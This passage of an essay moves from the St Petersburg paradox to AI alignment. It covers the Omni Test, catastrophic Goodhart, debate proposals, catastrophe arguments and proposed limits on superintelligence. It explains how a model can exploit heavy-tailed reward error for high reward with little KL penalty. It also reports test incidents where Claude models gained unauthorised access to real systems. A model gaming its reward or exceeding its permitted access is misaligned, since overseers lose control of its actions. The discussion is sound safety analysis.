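Doubling the bank's money adds only a dollar to the fair price. Someone who wants a rule for pricing real gambles might reasonably stop here, since the absurd price came from assuming unlimited money, which no casino has.

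Hájek answered this complaint in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a stranger offers you the game and you think there is only one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine. The offer still has infinite expected value, because a trillionth of infinity is infinity. You can avoid this result only by giving the offer a probability of exactly zero of being genuine, but your evidence isn't that conclusive, and zero seems to belong to impossible things. Hájek describes this as a choice between practical irrationality, if you let the game dominate your decisions, and theoretical irrationality, if you rule it out completely.

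His answer also rules out the natural repair of telling us to maximise expected utility only when it is finite. Limiting a theory's scope works only if the excluded cases don't affect the ordinary ones. When the formula for a block on a slope failed on a level table, physicists could limit it to blocks that are already sliding. But if every decision carries some tiny chance of leading to a St Petersburg game, limiting the theory to finite expected utilities excludes every decision. Hájek made a similar point about choosing between Chinese food and pizza for dinner, using a related game that has no expected value at all.

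The problem also arises without infinity. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the bank could cover a run of a quadrillion tosses. With such a bank, the game has an expected value of about a quadrillion dollars, so this possibility alone is worth about $1,000 to you.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed in 1738 that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If a prize's utility is proportional to its logarithm, and we ignore the player's other wealth, the game is worth only $4. But the paradox returns if heads on toss n pays 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, because the logarithms of the prizes then double with each toss, as the original prizes did.

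An upper limit on utility would also block this, and the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended one. Hájek objects that nobody can say where the limit is or why there should be one. A limit looks especially odd if the prizes are additional people living good lives, since each person should presumably count as much as the last.

Hájek has defended in print accepting that the game has infinite value. A game that ends without a prize if the first ten tosses are all tails is worth $10, one that allows eleven tosses is worth $11, and so on. The full game never pays less than any of these and sometimes pays more, so it should be worth more than all of them. Unlike in Pascal's Wager, the infinite case continues the trend of the finite ones. But the trend is open to doubt even for finite games, since few people would pay $1 million for a version with a limit of a million tosses, even from a bank that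 could certainly pay.

The objection that the game is unrealistic therefore counts against only one use of it. A theory of rational choice is meant to hold universally, so a test case for it only has to be possible. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine makes the same point about imaginary cases of true belief without knowledge, adding that staging them in real life would waste money. 80,000 Hours also argues that failures of expected value at the extremes should worry governments and charities that use it every day. Even so, when Wiblin asked how to make everyday decisions, Hájek said that for practical purposes we have to be dogmatic and give such scenarios probability zero.

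### How far to trust a verdict about a strange case

Williamson, who warned about fool's counterexamples, has a general explanation for them. We judge cases with heuristics we don't notice using, and these sometimes give false results, which can make a true theory seem to fail.

One of Williamson's examples is the assumption that small changes don't matter. If someone in London takes a step, we assume they are still there. This is nearly always right, but if it were always right, nobody could walk out of London. Hájek's argument about Stephen Hawking similarly assumes that losing the movement of one finger could not end a mental life. That conclusion is very plausible, but the smallness of the change would not be enough to support it without the other things we know about minds and fingers.

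In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, the philosopher Edouard Machery goes further, arguing that we judge philosophical cases the same way we judge what we read in a newspaper or a novel, without a special faculty of intuition. Machery nevertheless considers it indefensible to use these judgements to establish what must be true of things like knowledge or responsibility. We have plenty of practice making everyday judgements about coins and dice, but none with infinitely many tosses or lines without width.

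Williamson's conclusion is less sceptical. Visual illusions show that our eyes rely on fallible shortcuts, but we can still learn about the world by looking, and we can learn which conditions mislead us. The even numbers are an example. We expect a collection to be larger than any part of it, and for finite collections it always is. But we can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, without running out of either. The pairing gives us a reason to reject the expectation, and our experience with finite collections explains why we had it. To dismiss the die as a fool's counterexample, a defender of the ratio formula needs a similar explanation of why we wrongly expect that a die, given that it landed even, landed even.

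## Testing alignment proposals and arguments about arbitrarily capable AI

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Ideally, a method for doing this would keep working on systems more capable than those available to test. Nobody knows how capable such systems will become, so one option is to consider the extreme case of an AI with no limits.

### The Omni Test

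In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, turns this into a three-step test of AI designs called the Omni Test.

1. Suppose that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses.
2. Work out what the design would make it do.
3. If the answer includes serious harm, treat that as a bug, even if you never expect the AI to have such power.

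The AI can pass either by using unlimited power well or by failing safely, for example by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that fails the test to a rocket whose code would crash, and whose engines would explode, if four planets lined up. NASA engineers would call this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because correct code wouldn't blow up the rocket under any arrangement of the planets. A crash in one odd case suggests that the code mishandles some more general kind of case.

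The comparison isn't perfect, since planets do sometimes line up and no AI will ever be omnipotent. Yudkowsky answers that we can't be very confident about how much an advanced AI can do or how quickly it can act. The test shows where a design depends on a guess about either.

One such design has programmers watch the AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This works if a gain takes a week, but not if it happens faster than a person can react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until a programmer approves. An AI with a list of forbidden plans also becomes more dangerous as it thinks of plans that nobody put on the list. If it is instead restricted to approved kinds of plan, it doesn't use a new kind until someone approves it.

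The second step can be hard. Nobody can read a modern language model's program and see what it would do with unlimited power, and a model trained to pause might not pause in circumstances unlike its training. The test is easier to apply when a design contains an explicit rule, such as "choose the output with the highest score".

### Choosing outputs by a proxy

Suppose an AI generates many answers to a question and a scoring program picks the best. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. Call an answer's score U, its true value V and the scoring error X, so that

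U = V + X

Let V follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the error be independent of the value. A more capable AI can search through more answers and find higher scores, so the extreme case is a very large U. The expected true value of an answer with score u is

E[V | U = u] = ∫ v φ(v) f(u − v) dv / ∫ φ(v) f(u − v) dv

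where φ is the density of V and f is the density of the error. If the error is also standard normal, this is simply u/2. If the error instead follows the standard Cauchy distribution, it has heavy tails, which means that very large errors are much more common. The curves look similar near the middle, but the chance of an error above 10 is about 3 per cent for the Cauchy and practically zero for the normal.

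| Score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 |

At a score of 1, the two kinds of error give almost the same result. At a score of 10, the answer chosen under normal error is extremely good, while the one chosen under Cauchy error is barely better than average. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second under normal error, but the second is about 70,000 times as likely as the first under Cauchy error.

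The problem also appears at less extreme scores. Under Cauchy error, an answer with a score of 5 is worth less on average than one with a score of 2. Someone who tested the design only up to a score of 2 would find that answers improved as scores rose, and might expect this to continue.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of this result for an AI that accepts only outputs above some score. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail, the expected true value falls back to the average as the required score rises without limit. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the independent error has a light enough tail instead, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

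Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn a high reward from a program that has learned from human judgements. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, because they hope to keep the new model to outputs for which the reward is fairly accurate. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

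Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's outputs has a reward error of a million. If the new model produces such outputs once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.0002.

The proof doesn't show that current reward programs have this flaw. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source ones and found their rewards consistent with light tails, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, so developers who know about the failure at the extreme can check whether their reward has either property.

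But light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption. They found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the true value and the error have light tails. They also constructed an example with a light-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error in which pursuing the proxy too far is again harmful.

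### Debate with perfect debaters

A proposal can work at the extreme and fail in ordinary cases, the reverse of a heavy-tailed proxy. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge may know far less than either AI. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

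One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in an enormous range. Alice, one of the debaters, gives a total for the range and a total for each half. If her overall total is wrong but the totals for the halves add up to it, at least one of those must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. For a range of a trillion numbers, this takes about 40 rounds.

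Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debates like this can settle every problem in PSPACE, with a judge that needs only a modest amount of computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however long it takes. But they call the result an analogy, since they don't expect practical machine learning to produce debaters this good.

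The prime-counting debate could go wrong with weaker debaters, because Bob has to know which half contains the false total. A perfect Bob can count the primes, but a real one might not be able to, and Alice could then win with a wrong answer. So showing that debate works in the limit of perfect debaters doesn't show that it works with weaker ones, just as the pulley formula with squared masses was right at every extreme but wrong for masses of 2 kg and 1 kg.

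Giving unlimited power only to the dishonest debater is a harder test of the proposal than giving it to both, so it may be the better extreme case to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) covers this case. It describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its own computing time is limited, whatever strategy its opponent uses. Developers would then need an honest debater that is good enough rather than perfect, though they would still have to train one that finds the honest strategy. The guarantee also covers only problems for which such a protocol exists.

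*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses the judge's limits. Its central result is that whenever a debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to inspect only a very small part of it. The amount inspected grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles it. This would save a great deal of human time, but the guarantee again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

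### Arguments from arbitrarily capable AI

People also argue that advanced AI is dangerous by imagining an AI without limits. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise the usual worry that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. Anyone who assumes such great capacities doesn't have to explain how the AI would get past any particular obstacle. But we also need a premise about the AI's goals to conclude that it would destroy humanity, and not just that it could.

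In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, such as few power cuts, rather than by which actions are acceptable. The objective is an imperfect version of what the AI's designer wants, and the AI knows its environment well enough to find the plan that scores highest. They prove that under certain conditions almost any such objective leads to catastrophe. Avoiding this by writing a better objective would take an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences.

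They illustrate this with a humanoid robot. If its controls are set at random, it falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would do everything in its power to achieve it, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. The danger in their model therefore comes from competence, and they also prove that limiting the AI's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The proxy example is similar, since moderate scores give the best results under Cauchy error, and checking only the two ends of the scale would miss them.

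Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. A critic can accept the mathematics and still doubt that trained AIs relentlessly maximise their training objectives. An AI that has learned to imitate acceptable actions, or that stops when its task is done, may not behave like the agent in the proof.

Another objection is that real AIs have limits. They have to run experiments, wait for deliveries and deal with people who refuse to cooperate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend the view of AI as a "normal technology". They want grounded analysis of a topic that tends to attract speculation, and they don't mean that AI will be mundane or predictable. Someone who shares this outlook could say that we learn as little about real AIs from imagining an omnipotent one as we learn about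 casinos from imagining a bank with infinite money.

The objection succeeds if the danger appears only at the extreme, but an AI far from omnipotent can still be capable enough to get round a particular safeguard. To rely on the AI's limits, we have to know what they are and how much capability the safeguard can withstand. Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't let safety rest on such guesses. He accepts estimating an AI's real abilities and adding precautions based on the estimate, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence behind a design that we expect to be safe without them.

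### How good the guesses have been

Recent forecasts give some support to this caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

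Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

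Some forecasts were about right. Most forecasters expected no large effects on total economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of that year, and the result was 40.7 per cent, although they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

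These records show that experts can be wrong by decades about when AI will manage something, so a safeguard that depends on an AI being unable to do a particular thing could fail much sooner than its designers expect. The records don't show that AI will become arbitrarily capable, and no series of finite results could. The economic forecasts give more support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they suggest that AI can gain abilities quickly without affecting the world as quickly.

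People can also be wrong about what an AI can reach. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Omni Test is meant to expose assumptions like this one about an AI's options, as well as assumptions about its intelligence.

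Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the incidents. But it also concluded that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". This conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's view of precautions, though it rests on an ordinary configuration error and does not require assuming omnipotence.

### Repairing the design or limiting capability

When a design fails at the extreme, its developers can repair it or keep the AI away from the extreme. The Omni Test favours repair, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before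 passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

Altman and Brockman don't think this repair would be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. So an AI might pass the Omni Test, in the sense of never causing a catastrophe, and still be unacceptable to someone who wants people to make the important decisions. The result of the test depends on whether losing control counts as a harm in itself.

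Limits on capability also depend on the kind of estimate Yudkowsky distrusts, because someone has to estimate how capable an AI is and how much capability the safeguards can handle. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This is another proxy, and a company could look for ways to stay under the limit by making its models more powerful without improving the score. But the thresholds would let developers check their safeguards in stages instead of proving now that a design will be safe at any level of capability. If Marklund and colleagues are right about fixed objectives, some limit is necessary however carefully anyone writes the objective.

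According to Constantin, the proposal would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it doesn't specify where that threshold is, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards would still be a real restriction if someone had the power to refuse permission, but the proposal doesn't specify who that would be.
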